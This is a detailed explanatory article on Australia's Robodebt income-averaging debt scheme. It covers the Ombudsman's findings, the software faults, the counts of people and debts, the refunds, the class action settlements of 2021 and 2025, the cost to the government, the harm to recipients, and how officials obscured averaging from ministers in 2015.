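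DHS first told the committee that it referred about 10 per cent of all debts to collection agencies, and later said 20 per cent. For debts raised between July 2016 and February 2017, the figure was 42 per cent. About 5,000 people learned that they might owe money only when a collector contacted them, because DHS had sent its letters to the wrong address or online account. The agencies earned a commission on what they recovered, while agencies collecting for the tax office received a flat fee for each case. Nobody had to establish at this stage that the debt was correct. If a person disputed it, the agency sent the case back to DHS, but the committee noted that people did not necessarily know they could ask for the case to be returned.

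Ms H asked for a reassessment on 3 November 2016. Twenty days later a compliance officer looked at her case and wrongly concluded that she had worked for the business all year. DHS then mistakenly sent her a letter saying that the review was complete and she did not need to do anything more. On 2 December a collection agency demanded the full $5,874.53. DHS cancelled the debt on 18 January 2017, after another officer assessed the case by hand. Since December 2010, DHS had held the evidence that she was right.

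### Faults in the software

Some errors had nothing to do with averaging. The Royal Commission, in the overview in Tasmanian Times, lists these faults:

- The software sometimes deleted income that people had previously declared.
- It failed to match some employers' names and counted the same earnings twice.
- It treated certain allowances and other payments incorrectly.
- People had trouble uploading documents, and at times the whole platform stopped working.

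The name fault arose because people often called an employer by a different name from the one in tax records. Someone might have told Centrelink that they worked at "Maccas", the Australian nickname for McDonald's, while the tax records listed a company name. If the software treated these as two jobs, a person who had earned $600 and declared all of it would appear to have earned $1,200. Under the old process, an officer could look up the employer's business number or ask the person.

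Wrong employment dates came from employers, and OCI could not detect them unless the recipient noticed the error. If a student worked for two weeks in each holiday and the employer reported only the first and last days, the tax data might show one continuous job. The software would then spread the wages over the months in between. Glenn learned that DHS was discussing with the tax office how to get better dates from employers.

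### The Ombudsman's findings in April 2017

Glenn found serious problems with OCI's letters, its portal and the help available to users. He blamed poor planning, too little testing and too fast a rollout, and recommended that DHS evaluate the system thoroughly before expanding it. He was more favourable about its accuracy, concluding that OCI could calculate the debt correctly if people could collect their income details and enter them properly. He was also satisfied that its debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS" when it made each decision.

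The first of these conclusions is plausible for the calculator itself, because OCI applied much the same income test as before when it had the right income for every fortnight. But the Ombudsman had based his view mainly on the written business rules, which he thought dealt properly with allowances, leave pay and other special cases. The Royal Commission later found that the software handled some of these payments wrongly.

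His second conclusion is much weaker, because DHS had chosen what information it would have. It could have asked employers for payroll records, and in Ms H's case it already had the right date on file. A calculation that follows every rule can still produce the wrong result if the income it uses is wrong.

Six of the complaints that Glenn investigated show how far an average could be from the truth:

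| Person | OCI debt | After reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Ms B | $1,441.64 | $267.51 |
| Ms C | $4,386.09 | $507.55 |
| Ms D | $2,203.24 | $332.21 |
| Ms G | $2,914.20 | $610.07 |
| Ms H | $5,874.53 | $0 |
| Mr S | $3,777.43 | $0 |

Together these people owed $20,597 according to OCI and $1,717 once DHS had better information, a fall of about 92 per cent. They had all complained, so their cases were probably worse than most, but nobody could say by how much. DHS told Glenn that it had not estimated how many debts were too high or too low. He suggested that it check a large sample, including people who had never replied.

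Critics at the time often said that OCI had an error rate of 20 per cent. Glenn objected that this was the share of people who explained the discrepancy after getting a letter and so had no debt. He was right that a letter asking for an explanation is not in itself an error. The share was similar under the old process, between 17 and 26 per cent from 2007 to 2010, but this does not show that OCI was as accurate. The 20 per cent excluded people who never replied, even if their debts were wrong. OCI also worked on lower-risk files, so one would expect more of them to end without a debt. The similar share may therefore mean that averaging was producing debts where an officer would have found none.

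Glenn's recommendations included explaining averaging in the letters, reconsidering certain recovery fees, and asking employers or banks for records when people had genuinely tried and failed to get them. He did not say whether averaging was lawful. The Royal Commission later found reason to think that his office had let DHS influence the report (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, *Robodebt*, 2023).

### Which checks came back

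By January 2017 OCI was under heavy public criticism, and according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, DHS paused it while making improvements. In February DHS introduced a revised version, Employment Income Confirmation. Most of the changes Glenn lists made it easier to reply or brought staff back into the process.

DHS began sending the first letter and first reminder by registered post, and gave people 28 days from the day they received the letter to respond. They could log in with a code instead of a myGov account. If they had no payslips, they could enter the net pay shown on their bank statements and let the software estimate the gross amount. The portal showed a provisional result so people could see a possible debt and correct their figures before accepting it.

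A compliance officer now took over if the person disputed their employer, dates of employment or the total, had certain less common kinds of income, or could not find any records. If someone had not finished the review after a second reminder, DHS tried to ring them. It also undertook to pause recovery during an internal review and not to use debt collectors until it was satisfied that the person had received the notice.

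What happened to the recovery fee is less clear. Glenn writes in one passage that DHS would stop adding it automatically when a person had not made contact, but in another that the department would still do so if it had asked for an excuse and received no reply. In practice, people who did not reply could still be charged. An officer added the fee to Amato's debt in February 2018, although DHS had never reached her.

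Her case also shows the limits of the other checks, most of which began only after a person had replied. DHS did not go back to reading files before it sent letters, or to routinely asking employers for payroll records.

The revised version needed far more staff than DHS had planned for. The Royal Commission called the online part of the scheme "an abject failure" and found that DHS had to bring in large numbers of temporary and agency workers to handle enquiries.

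The last version, Check and Update Past Income, began in September 2018. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Inquiry into Centrelink's compliance program* (Manthorpe, 2019) gives 1 October as the date from which people received letters under the new system. Those who had received their first letter earlier stayed on the old system because DHS said that moving them was not feasible. Under the new system, DHS filtered discrepancies better before writing to people and made more effort to get a reply, so it raised fewer debts.

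In a follow-up report in April 2019, Manthorpe found that DHS had made significant progress on the 2017 recommendations. DHS also had to reduce a smaller share of debts after issuing them than it had under OCI. This could mean that the debts were more accurate, perhaps partly because of better filtering, but inaccurate debts that nobody challenged would not be counted in that share.

Manthorpe made four further recommendations. He asked DHS to explain averaging in its first letters, to warn people that it might use tax office data if they did not update their details, and to explain debts and recovery fees better. Two years earlier, Glenn had also recommended that DHS explain averaging. DHS had improved the letters, the portal and access to staff, but it could still average the income of anyone who did not reply.

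### How far automation was to blame

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* quotes the Royal Commission as writing that automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". The manual version of 2015–16 helps test this claim because officers handled those cases and worked out the debts themselves. DHS had already stopped asking employers for records, and if a person did not reply, or replied only in part, the officer averaged the tax office figure. The result for someone who had moved house was much the same as it would have been under OCI.

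Averaged debts did not depend on the software. An officer raised Amato's in 2018, when staff were again doing much of the work. Human review did not reliably catch mistakes either, as the first reassessment of Ms H's case shows. An officer could prevent a false debt only by looking for better evidence and acting on it, and DHS's instructions had made officers much less likely to do so.

The effect of automation is easier to see among people who did reply. In the manual version, as Glenn noted, they all spoke to a compliance officer, who could listen to an explanation and help them give the right figures. An officer might have asked Mr S whether he had worked every week. After he confirmed the yearly total, OCI produced a debt by the next day. Automation, or the way DHS had designed it, also caused the duplicated employers, the automatic fee and people's difficulties with the portal.

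OCI's speed made these problems worse. From September 2016, the number of letters it sent each week roughly equalled the number of discrepancies officers had once investigated in a year. Mistakes that staff might have noticed and corrected in a small programme reached many people before DHS had properly evaluated the pilots or the manual version.

The two causes also depended on each other. Meers and colleagues explain that the decision to rely on averaged tax data was "fundamental to the efficiency and scale of the system", because otherwise officers would have had to obtain payroll records. OCI would have stalled without averaging whenever someone failed to reply, which happened most of the time in the pilots. If DHS had used averaging without OCI, the number of averaged debts would have depended on how many officers it could employ.

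If DHS had kept the software but continued asking employers for fortnightly records, it would have avoided most of the false debts described here, though not the technical faults or the trouble people had with the portal. If it had kept averaging but had officers do the work, it would have raised fewer false debts and given people who phoned a better chance of correcting theirs, but it would not have helped those who never saw the letters.

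## How many debts were raised, and what happened to the money

Until November 2019, DHS kept averaging the incomes of people who did not reply. By then it had raised debts against about 650,000 people, roughly two-thirds of whom had debts based on averaging. Other published totals run from about 400,000 to more than a million, mostly because some count people and others count debts or letters. One person could receive several letters and have several debts, and some people who received a letter never had a debt.

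### What the published totals count

The most useful count comes from the class action, because the two sides had to group people by how DHS had calculated their debts. According to Murphy's June 2021 judgment, about 433,000 people had debts based wholly or partly on averaging. Of these, 381,000 had paid something and 52,000 had paid nothing. About 13,000 others had started with an averaged debt, but DHS had since recalculated it from payslips or bank statements and arrived at a figure lower than they had paid.

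The remaining 202,000 of the roughly 648,000 class members fell into two groups, which Murphy does not count separately. Some had a recalculated debt at least as large as the amount they had paid. Others never had an averaged debt, because they had sent in their income details when DHS first wrote to them.

These numbers are approximate because DHS did not record debts in these categories, and sorting them meant inspecting files by hand. The class also excluded people who had paid nothing if the government had already told them it would not pursue the debt.

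| What was counted | Number | Period or date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrepancies with no review started | 866,857 | 2010–11 to 2012–13 | Internal DHS figures, late 2014 |
| Manual investigations | About 20,000 a year | Before 2015 | Meers and colleagues |
| Letters | About 20,000 a week | November 2016 to March 2017 | Parliament of Australia |
| People affected by the OCI | At least 200,000 | November 2016 to March 2017 | Parliament of Australia |
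| Reviews expected | 783,000 | 2016–17 | DHS forecast |
| People sent letters | More than 1 million | Whole scheme | Clarke and colleagues |
| Debts to be refunded | 470,000 | May 2020 | Government announcement |
| People in the class, with debts of any kind | About 648,000 | June 2021 | Murphy |
| People with averaged debts | About 433,000 | June 2021 | Murphy |
| Face value of averaged debts | At least $1.763 billion | June 2021 | Murphy |
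| People who paid towards averaged debts | About 381,000 | June 2021 | Murphy |
| Money collected on averaged debts | About $751 million | June 2021 | Murphy |

The number of letters sent is a poor guide to the number of people affected. At 20,000 a week, DHS would have sent about 430,000 letters between November 2016 and March 2017, roughly twice the Senate committee's minimum count of people affected. Reminders and debt notices could explain the difference. According to Clarke and colleagues, some people received four to ten follow-up letters. The 470,000 debts in the May 2020 announcement outnumber the 433,000 people because some people had more than one debt.

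Several well-known totals are harder to interpret. The Prime Minister of Australia's July 2023 statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, refers to "more than 500,000 victims", which is too many for the people with averaged debts and too few for the whole class. Field's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* refers to "400,000-plus debts", but this is probably the number of people rather than debts.

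The sources agree more closely on the dollar amounts. The Royal Commission, as quoted by Clarke and colleagues, put the cancelled debts at $1.751 billion and the refunds at $746 million. A Senate committee's earlier report, *Accountability and justice*, gives $1.73 billion and almost $752 million. These amounts are within about 2 per cent of Murphy's. The Senate report mistakenly describes the $752 million as the amount the government pursued people to repay. It was the amount they had paid, and their debts were about twice as large.

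Murphy's figures allow a simple breakdown of the $1.763 billion:

- $751 million that 381,000 people had paid
- about $744 million that the same people had not yet paid
- $268 million in debts on which 52,000 people had paid nothing.

The average debt was therefore about $4,070 per person, and those who paid anything paid an average of about $1,970. People who had paid nothing had larger debts, averaging about $5,150 per person.

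### How much bigger the scheme was than the old checks

The most dramatic comparison, 20,000 letters a week against 20,000 investigations a year, does not show a 52-fold increase in investigations, because one review could produce several letters.

DHS's forecast for 2016–17 is a better comparison because it counts reviews over a year. DHS expected to do 783,000 reviews, 39 times the old number of 20,000. Its actual pace was slower. If at least 200,000 people went through the OCI in five months, at least 480,000 would have gone through in a full year at that rate, or 24 times as many as before. Even these comparisons involve different kinds of work, since an officer had read every one of the 20,000 files.

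The increase in debts was smaller. Under the old process, between 17 and 26 per cent of people explained the discrepancy and had no debt, so 20,000 investigations a year would have led to roughly 15,000 to 17,000 debts. The 648,000 people in the class received their debts over about four years and five months, or around 147,000 people a year, which is nine or ten times the old rate. This figure averages the whole scheme, including the small early stages and the slower final version, and it slightly understates the increase because some people had more than one debt.

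### The "20 per cent error rate" and who really owed money

The 20 per cent figure that Glenn disputed in 2017 was the share of people DHS reviewed whose cases ended without a debt. Nobody has worked out the error rate for debts, which is the share of all debts that were wrong.

The class action figures give the closest available measure of how many debts lacked a proper legal basis. When Justice Murphy gave judgment, about two-thirds of the people in the class had debts based on income averaging. This does not measure how many debts were for the wrong amount, because averaging could produce the correct amount for a person on a steady wage.

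In court, the government accepted that averaging could not establish a debt, but at first argued that it could keep some of the money because the people concerned had in fact been overpaid. It made this claim about four of the people leading the class action and an unspecified number of others. Their lawyers replied that Australian law recognised no such defence. The case settled on the first day of the trial, so the court never decided whether the defence existed or whether those four people had been overpaid.

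In 2020 the government decided to refund or cancel every debt based on averaging, without first recalculating what each person had been entitled to. This was the fair course, and probably the only practical one. A proper recalculation would have needed fortnightly pay records for hundreds of thousands of people, some from ten years earlier, and many employers no longer had them. The total of 433,000 therefore includes both people who had under-reported their income and people who had reported all of it, and without recalculating, the government could not find out how many were in each group.

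The 202,000 people who received nothing from the first settlement are a rough minimum for the number who owed something. DHS had calculated their debts mostly from payslips, bank statements and other information they had provided, which Murphy treated as accurate. Some of those debts may still have been wrong, because the software mishandled allowances and duplicated employers. The upper limit is near the full 648,000, so the range is too wide to settle any argument about how honest recipients were.

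"Owed something" also includes people who owed very little. Deanna Amato would count, because she owed $1.48. So would most of the people whose complaints the Ombudsman investigated in 2017. Parliament of Australia describes a man called Michael, whose debt fell from $3,000 to $50 after a review, so the original debt was 60 times what he owed. The amount by which DHS overstated its debts is also unknown, though it would be more useful for judging the scheme than the number of people who owed nothing.

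### The savings that did not arrive

The government announced the scheme's first stage in the May 2015 Budget, in a package it expected to save $1.7 billion over five years. Beach quotes the Royal Commission's finding that most of this was to come from the income-matching measure that became Robodebt. Parliament of Australia instead attributes all $1.7 billion to checks on income from 2010–11 to 2012–13.

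If that is right, meeting the forecast would have required an average of nearly $2,000 from each of the 866,857 discrepancies. Some people would have no debt and others would never pay, so the average from the rest would have had to be higher. Yet compliance officers had passed over these files in favour of cases with larger discrepancies and stronger signs of overpayment.

The government then extended the checks to more years and other kinds of income. In its 2016–17 budget update, it forecast savings of $3.7 billion over four years, or $2.1 billion in cash. The cash figure excludes debts that people would not yet have paid, which made up a large part of the forecast savings.

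DHS told the Senate committee in March 2017 that it had sought $300 million in the first half of the financial year and recovered $24 million, or 8 per cent. The average debt calculated by income averaging was $4,070, which would take almost 16 years to repay at the lowest rate of $5 a week. The committee doubted that the government would reach its savings target.

The New Daily (2023) reports Royal Commission figures showing that DHS referred nearly 300,000 Robodebt debts, worth $955 million, to private collection agencies. The agencies recovered $97 million, about 10%, and three companies earned $11.6 million between them. Recovery may have been low partly because DHS used the agencies for former recipients, who had no benefit payments from which it could deduct the debt.

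The averaged debts alone eventually came to slightly more than the $1.7 billion forecast in 2015, although by then the scheme covered more years. The forecast was close to the amount of debt the method could produce, but it was based on the false assumption that the debts were real. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Services Australia and DSS document the assumptions and data behind savings of this kind and give them to the Department of Finance for testing.

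### Refunds, cancelled debts and abandoned reviews

On 29 May 2020 the minister for government services, Stuart Robert, announced that the government would refund everything people had paid on debts raised wholly or partly through averaging, along with interest charges and recovery fees. A month later the government said it would also reduce unpaid averaged debts to zero. Services Australia began writing to people on 13 July and making refunds two weeks later.

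By the time the class action settled in November 2020, the government had refunded $707.9 million and still owed about $43 million. Cancelling debts took longer to finish. By March 2021, the government had cancelled the debts of 50,518 of the 52,000 people who had never paid anything.

Murphy thought it reasonable to infer that the class action had influenced these decisions, because a mediation and a trial were approaching. The government had conceded Amato's case in November 2019, but for six months afterwards it made no general promise to return the money.

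People with debts that DHS had calculated from their own payslips or bank statements got no refund, because the government regarded those debts as valid. A person who had responded to the first letter could therefore still have to pay, while someone who had under-reported by the same amount but ignored the letter had the debt cancelled. The class action's lawyers argued that the debts based on payslips or bank statements were also unlawful, because DHS had obtained the payslips through an unlawful process. Murphy thought this argument was more likely than not to fail at trial.

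In 2022 the government dropped its reviews of about 197,000 people, which DHS had begun or planned but never completed. The refunds did not cover these people. They do not add to the number of debts, because an unfinished review had not produced a debt. No one can say how many of them had been overpaid.

### The 2021 settlement

The first settlement was worth $112 million, including legal costs. The government had by then promised to return the money it had collected, so the main claim still in dispute was for interest on that money. Court-appointed barristers arguing for class members' interests valued that claim at between $39 million and $194 million. Murphy called the settlement "a very favourable one".

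Each person's share depended on how much they had paid and how long the government had held it. At 5 per cent simple interest, for example, someone who had paid $2,000 and waited two years for a refund would get $200. About 394,000 people qualified. The average share was about $260 after $8.4 million in legal costs but before distribution costs. The government made the payments in 2022.

The settlement included nothing for stress or stigma. The class had claimed damages for both, arguing that the government had been negligent, but Murphy doubted that the government owed recipients a legal duty of care when it raised debts. It was also uncertain whether a court could award damages for distress that did not amount to a psychiatric illness. People who had never paid anything towards their debts therefore got no money.

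In return, the whole class gave up the right to sue over the same matters. Murphy did not decide whether this barred claims for personal injury caused by a debt, but assumed for the purposes of his decision that it did. He allowed the about 680 people who had filed objections to leave the class action and keep their right to sue.

### The settlement of September 2025

The Royal Commission published thousands of documents that the class action's lawyers had not seen in 2020. In September 2024 two class members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked the Federal Court for permission to appeal against the 2021 settlement. They wanted to add a claim of misfeasance in public office, which applies when an official knowingly or recklessly acts outside the law and knows, or does not care, that this is likely to harm someone. In 2021 Murphy had seen little evidence that officials knew the scheme was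 unlawful.

The government settled before the appeal was heard, without admitting liability. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, announced that it would pay $475 million in compensation, which she said would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) puts the full cost at up to $548.5 million, which includes the compensation, as much as $13.5 million for legal costs and $60 million for running the payment scheme.

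Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. He thought that misfeasance was difficult to prove, but that the case against the officials was stronger for the period from 2017, when the scheme's problems were well known. Because the parties settled, the court did not find that any official had committed misfeasance.

People can choose a fixed payment or ask the administrator, the law firm Gordon Legal, to assess their losses individually. Their entitlement depends on the kind of debt they had:

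| Kind of debt | 2021 settlement | Fixed payment under the new settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged, nothing paid | None | $1,000, with evidence of loss |
| Averaged, some or all paid | Share based on interest | $1,750 |
| Recalculated at less than the person had paid | Share based on interest | $1,750 |
| Recalculated at the same as the person had paid, or more | None | $1,000, with evidence of loss |
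| Never averaged | None | None |

The fixed amounts are at the top of the ranges in the court's notice. People assessed individually could receive much more. They can claim for financial losses other than the debt itself, as well as up to $20,000 for distress and inconvenience that followed from a financial loss and up to $50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness or other personal injury. There is no limit on aggravated damages, which compensate people for harm made worse by the way they were treated. If the claims come to more than the fund holds, the administrator will reduce the individual awards in proportion. On the evidence before Beach, that reduction was likely to be small.

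Omni Bridgeway, the company that had funded the appeal, asked for 15 per cent of the compensation, or $71.25 million, arguing that nobody else would have taken the risk. Beach accepted this argument but allowed only $35 million. The company had spent or committed about $5.9 million, and the government had suggested a return of no more than six times that sum. After smaller deductions for the lead applicants and the barristers representing class members' interests, about $439.7 million remained for claims, plus interest. Anything left over goes back to the government.

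People had to register to receive anything, whereas in 2021 the government had identified and paid them itself. Many people had not answered official letters under Robodebt, and one objector told the court that vulnerable people were the least likely to realise they had to register. Beach thought the requirement was justified because the new claims were more complicated, although he acknowledged that some class members probably struggled with any official process.

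About 116,000 people had registered, which Beach gives as a rate of 34.4 per cent. That rate implies a base of around 337,000 people, so it cannot be a share of the whole class. The broadcaster SBS reported about 125,000 registered claimants, perhaps because it included late registrations.

According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, last updated on 21 October 2026, Gordon Legal expected to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying individual claims in mid-2028. Some people will therefore wait more than ten years from their first letter to their final payment.

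### What the scheme cost the government

The lowest well-documented estimate of the net cost is the Royal Commission's figure of $565.2 million, which Bill Shorten read out as the responsible minister in July 2023 (*Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*). The Commission estimated that the government had spent $971.4 million on setting up, running, suspending and winding back the scheme, including incidental costs. The difference of about $406 million is presumably the savings that the Commission set against the spending. Those savings must have come from somewhere other than the averaged debts, because the government had promised to return all the money it collected on them.

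This estimate came two years before the new settlement. Adding the settlement's full $548.5 million gives a net cost of up to $1.11 billion. The final figure will be lower if the administrator spends less than its limit or returns part of the compensation. Refunds do not change the net cost because they only returned money the government had taken.

An August 2023 working paper by Clarke and colleagues put the net cost much higher, at about $3 billion. The paper also predates the new settlement, so the settlement cannot explain the gap. Such a total is hard to reach without counting either cancelled debts or unrealised savings as losses. For example, the Commission's figure of $971.4 million for spending and the $1.751 billion in cancelled debts add up to $2.72 billion.

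Cancelled debts are a loss only to the extent that people owed the money. Some did, but treating the whole sum as a loss assumes that the averages were right. The government also did not lose money by failing to make savings that were never available. The Commission's estimate plus the new settlement is the better guide to the cost to public funds.

When the government agreed to the new settlement, Information Age reported the class action lawyers' estimate that people may have won or been refunded more than $2.4 billion in total. The lawyers probably added the $1.763 billion in averaged debts, the $112 million settlement and the $548.5 million settlement, which come to $2.42 billion. But more than $1 billion of that is debt that nobody had paid, and some of the rest goes to lawyers, the funder and administration. People have received or may receive about $1.3 billion in cash, of which $751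 million is a refund of money they had paid.

None of these estimates includes the value of the time people spent looking for old payslips and waiting on the phone, or of the work done by the community organisations that helped them.

### Harm to recipients

The Senate committee that examined the scheme in 2017 held nine public hearings and received 156 submissions and more than 1,400 emails. The Parliament of Australia quotes a Queensland legal service whose clients feared that debt collectors would damage their credit ratings, or that they would fall behind on their mortgages and lose their homes. Many people had received letters in the weeks before Christmas, when money was already short. Some people paid debts they did not believe they owed because challenging them was too difficult or stressful. Others assumed the government would not make a mistake.

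Murphy writes that many people who objected to the 2021 settlement told the Federal Court of serious anxiety, financial hardship, and shame at being wrongly branded as welfare cheats. Some had thought about suicide. The Royal Commission later called the scheme's ill effects "varied, extensive, devastating and continuing", in a passage that Shorten quoted.

This evidence comes from people who came forward, so it cannot show what share of recipients suffered in these ways. Some of those affected had small debts and cleared them with a phone call. But people described the same experiences to a parliamentary committee, a court and a royal commission, several years apart. The harm is also easy to explain, because DHS was demanding an average of about $4,000 from people who were, or had recently been, on some of the lowest incomes in the country, and many of them could not find out why.

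Several families have linked a relative's suicide to the scheme. In 2021, a mother told the Federal Court that her son had died after the government demanded a debt she said he did not owe. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving debts and struggling to clear their names. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia's Robodebt scheme*, the Commission was confident that there were other such deaths. Two mothers spoke at the hearing in June 2026. Beach wrote that there were "many documented cases" of people whose deaths were connected to a debt.

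These findings support the conclusion that the scheme contributed to some deaths, but they do not establish how many. Suicide usually has more than one cause, and a death that followed a debt notice was not necessarily caused by it. Neither Murphy nor Beach had to decide what caused any particular death, and the government settled without admitting liability.

The new settlement allows claims over deaths. A person who was close to someone who died can seek compensation if an averaged debt materially contributed to the death and the death materially contributed to the claimant's recognised psychiatric illness. The dead person's estate can also claim for the losses that person suffered, and for funeral costs if the debt contributed to the death. Gordon Legal will decide these claims on the balance of probabilities, meaning whether a connection is more likely than not. It will consider only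 deaths for which someone has registered a claim, so its decisions will not produce a complete count of such deaths.

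## Who authorised the scheme in 2015

The Expenditure Review Committee, a group of senior ministers that decides on budget proposals for Cabinet, authorised Robodebt on 25 March 2015. The proposal in front of them did not mention income averaging, and its checklist stated that it needed no legislation. Yet DHS officials had built the scheme around averaging, and DSS had warned them in writing that the law did not support it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) traces, often email by email, how the text changed:

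| Date | Document | Averaging | Legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2014 | DHS's draft budget proposal | May use "income smoothing" | Not needed |
| 15 January 2015 | Draft brief for the Minister for Human Services | Will use income smoothing | May be needed |
| 22 January | Revised attachment to the brief | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| 12 February | Minute to the Minister for Social Services | Not mentioned by name | Needed, on DSS's advice |
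| 27 February | Draft Cabinet proposal, as amended that day | No change to how DHS assesses income | Not needed |
| 25 March | Proposal before the committee | No change to how DHS assesses income | Not needed |

### DHS designs the proposal

The idea came from the middle ranks of DHS while Scott Morrison was still immigration minister. Early in 2014, staff in the Customer Compliance Branch were looking for ways to use tax data without first checking it with employers. A paper of 28 March set out the core of the later scheme, in which DHS would send people the tax office's figures and apply them to anyone who did not respond.

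Scott Britton, who ran the branch, and Jason Ryman, one of his directors, developed the idea. Britton reported to Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible for business integrity. By January 2015 Withnell reported to Malisa Golightly, a deputy secretary, who reported to Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department.

Ryman wrote in his June 2014 minute that legislation was not a barrier, because he read one section of the Social Security Act as allowing DHS to average income. He thought the obstacle was departmental policy, which DHS might be able to change by presenting the idea as deregulation. A month later a DHS lawyer, John Barnett, raised concerns about the accuracy of the debts and suggested that DHS tell people about a possible debt without quoting an amount. Ryman commented that this would "appear to defeat the purpose".

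DHS also had figures that should have worried it. In November 2014 a project officer tested averaging on cases from 2010–11 and found an overpayment in 94 per cent of them. A December summary recorded that averaging increased debts by 13.06 per cent.

The draft budget proposal of 12 December nevertheless had a "yes" beside a question about whether anyone had assessed the legal risk, and a "no" beside one about whether the proposal required legislation. The NACC found no evidence that DHS's lawyers had seen the draft or the checklist.

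### What DSS advised in 2014

Britton had mentioned the idea to DSS by the middle of 2014 and noted some interest. Officials from DHS and DSS met to discuss it on 14 October. Two DSS officers who attended meetings that month told the NACC that they had thought it laughable, or so bad that it made them want to swear. Neither told DHS this, and DHS came away believing that DSS liked the idea.

DSS then asked its own specialists. On 7 November David Mason, an acting director in the means testing branch, replied that averaging over a long period was not consistent with the legislation, which assessed employment income fortnightly, so a debt calculated this way could be wrong in law. He could not see how DHS would defend it in a tribunal or court, particularly when it had the power to ask employers for the real figures.

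Mason also warned that DSS could not let such a debt reach a tribunal, and that DHS would have to investigate fully whenever someone sought a review. DHS later acted similarly when Madeleine Masterton sued, recalculating her debt to nil.

The formal legal advice followed on 18 December and was much shorter. Simon Jordan, a DSS lawyer, wrote that an averaged debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". This was less definite than Mason's advice, but neither document supported DHS. Murray Kimber, a DSS branch manager, had told colleagues in November that they would rule out the idea and tell DHS once the lawyers had replied. Nobody did so before Christmas, and DHS kept drafting.

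### A brief for the new minister

Morrison became Minister for Social Services on 23 December 2014. DHS had its own minister, Marise Payne, but she was going on leave, so Campbell briefed Morrison directly on 30 December. Morrison asked for options to protect welfare spending, especially against fraud, and DHS already had one nearly ready.

On 8 January Ryman asked DHS's lawyers three questions, including whether the department could automatically apply an assessment when someone failed to respond. Their reply addressed all three but not the lawfulness of averaging, which he had not asked about.

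The draft brief that Golightly sent to Campbell in the early hours of 15 January was fairly frank. It said that DHS would use "income smoothing" in place of the "current cumbersome process" of working out income by the fortnight, and that this would require a policy change and possibly a change in the law. As far as the NACC could tell, the brief was the first document about the proposal that Campbell received.

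DSS told DHS on 20 January that the proposal "is not supported by current policy or legislation" and that DSS's lawyers had confirmed the conflict with the fortnightly test. Catherine Halbert, the DSS manager who sent these objections, added that her department felt "particularly strongly" about this measure.

Two days later Andrew Whitecross, the DSS manager who had advised against the proposal, made the same case to Withnell by telephone. He said an average could not establish that someone had been overpaid in a particular fortnight unless DHS also gathered other information. According to Whitecross, Withnell did not dispute this but replied that DHS lacked the staff to gather that information. Withnell also said the scheme would fall short of its forecast savings if DHS left out small discrepancies and people who had been on benefit for only part of the period. Nobody contradicted Whitecross's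 account, and it is strong evidence that Withnell understood both the objection and the staffing and savings problems DHS would face if it accepted it.

Whitecross ended the call expecting to hear no more about the proposal. That afternoon, one of Ryman's staff drafted a question asking DHS's lawyers whether anything prevented the use of averaging. Ryman told her to hold off because he thought DHS was "very safe" on the policy advice it had. At 4.27 pm, Withnell sent Golightly a revised attachment after removing every reference to smoothing and legislation.

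Golightly passed this version to Campbell at 5.37 pm, less than two hours after sending her a draft that still described the smoothing method. Campbell replied that the brief was looking "much more 'punchy'".

When DSS saw the new version on 23 January, its officers put back a warning about legislation. Golightly objected to the force of their comments and asked Halbert why DSS could not simply state that the proposal needed legislation. Whitecross took this as a request to tone the comments down, and did so. The warning remained, but without the explanation that averaging was the reason for it.

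Withnell proposed either changing DSS's "would" to "may" or attributing the opinion to DSS, and Golightly chose to attribute it. Withnell also remarked that DHS could run the measure under existing arrangements, but at a higher cost. Golightly wanted to keep that "up our sleeve".

### The minute of February 2015

Payne discussed the brief with Golightly by phone on 2 February. In her notes she wrote "what can we do [without] having to legislate". She made changes to later drafts, and on 12 February her office received the final minute, signed by Golightly, to send on to Morrison.

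The minute he received recorded, on page 10, DSS's advice that the income-matching measure would need legislative change. But page 2 stated that DHS could carry out the planned "clean-up" under existing arrangements, although changes to policy and legislation would make it more effective. A reader could reasonably have concluded that some version of the measure was possible without a new law.

Morrison signed the minute on 20 February. As the senior minister in the portfolio, he had the power to let DHS develop a budget proposal, and he agreed to that and to DHS continuing to work with DSS on the policy and legislative changes. He could not approve the spending, which was a matter for the committee. He knew from the minute that DSS thought the law had to change. The minute did not include Mason's opinion that the resulting debts would be indefensible, and according to the NACC, the people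 who wrote it had stopped mentioning averaging by name.

### The meeting of 27 February

About five days after Morrison signed, Golightly told Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, that Morrison wanted to go ahead without legislation. Morrison denied this, and the NACC found no evidence that he had expressed that preference. It thought Golightly might have relied on Payne's comments, but more probably on a general belief among senior public servants that the government would avoid bills the Senate might reject.

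Wilson answered with what she called DSS's "bottom line". Unless Parliament amended the law, DHS could not change the way it calculated income.

On the morning of 27 February, Withnell and Britton went to see Kimber and his manager, Paul McBride, at DSS. Withnell told them that a revised proposal would use new data and digital tools but would not use averaging to calculate debts. He admitted to both inquiries that he had said this, and McBride confirmed it to the NACC. Britton did not remember hearing it and said it would have surprised him, because he had always understood averaging to be the essence of the plan.

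Back at DHS, Withnell had Ryman delete the passage on averaging from the draft Cabinet proposal. A sentence saying the new approach "will not change how income is assessed" replaced it. Withnell also had Ryman mark on the checklist that the proposal needed no legislation. Ryman sent the new text to Britton at 1.37 pm, about four hours after the meeting began.

DHS did not redesign the scheme to match. On 24 April, a month after the committee's approval, a DHS officer told a colleague who worked on means testing that, in the planned pilot, DHS would average the income of anyone who did not make contact.

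### The warnings that did not reach ministers

Several DSS officers doubted that the legal problem had been resolved. David Hertzberg, a DSS lawyer, advised on 4 March that the package as a whole would clearly need at least some legislation, and that how much would depend on details DHS had yet to settle. The next morning Kimber emailed Britton that the proposal "does need to indicate that legislative amendments will be required". Britton acknowledged the email, but DHS did not add the warning.

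A DHS budget officer held another message for three days before passing it to Ryman. A further message, recommending a correction to the checklist, seems never to have reached him.

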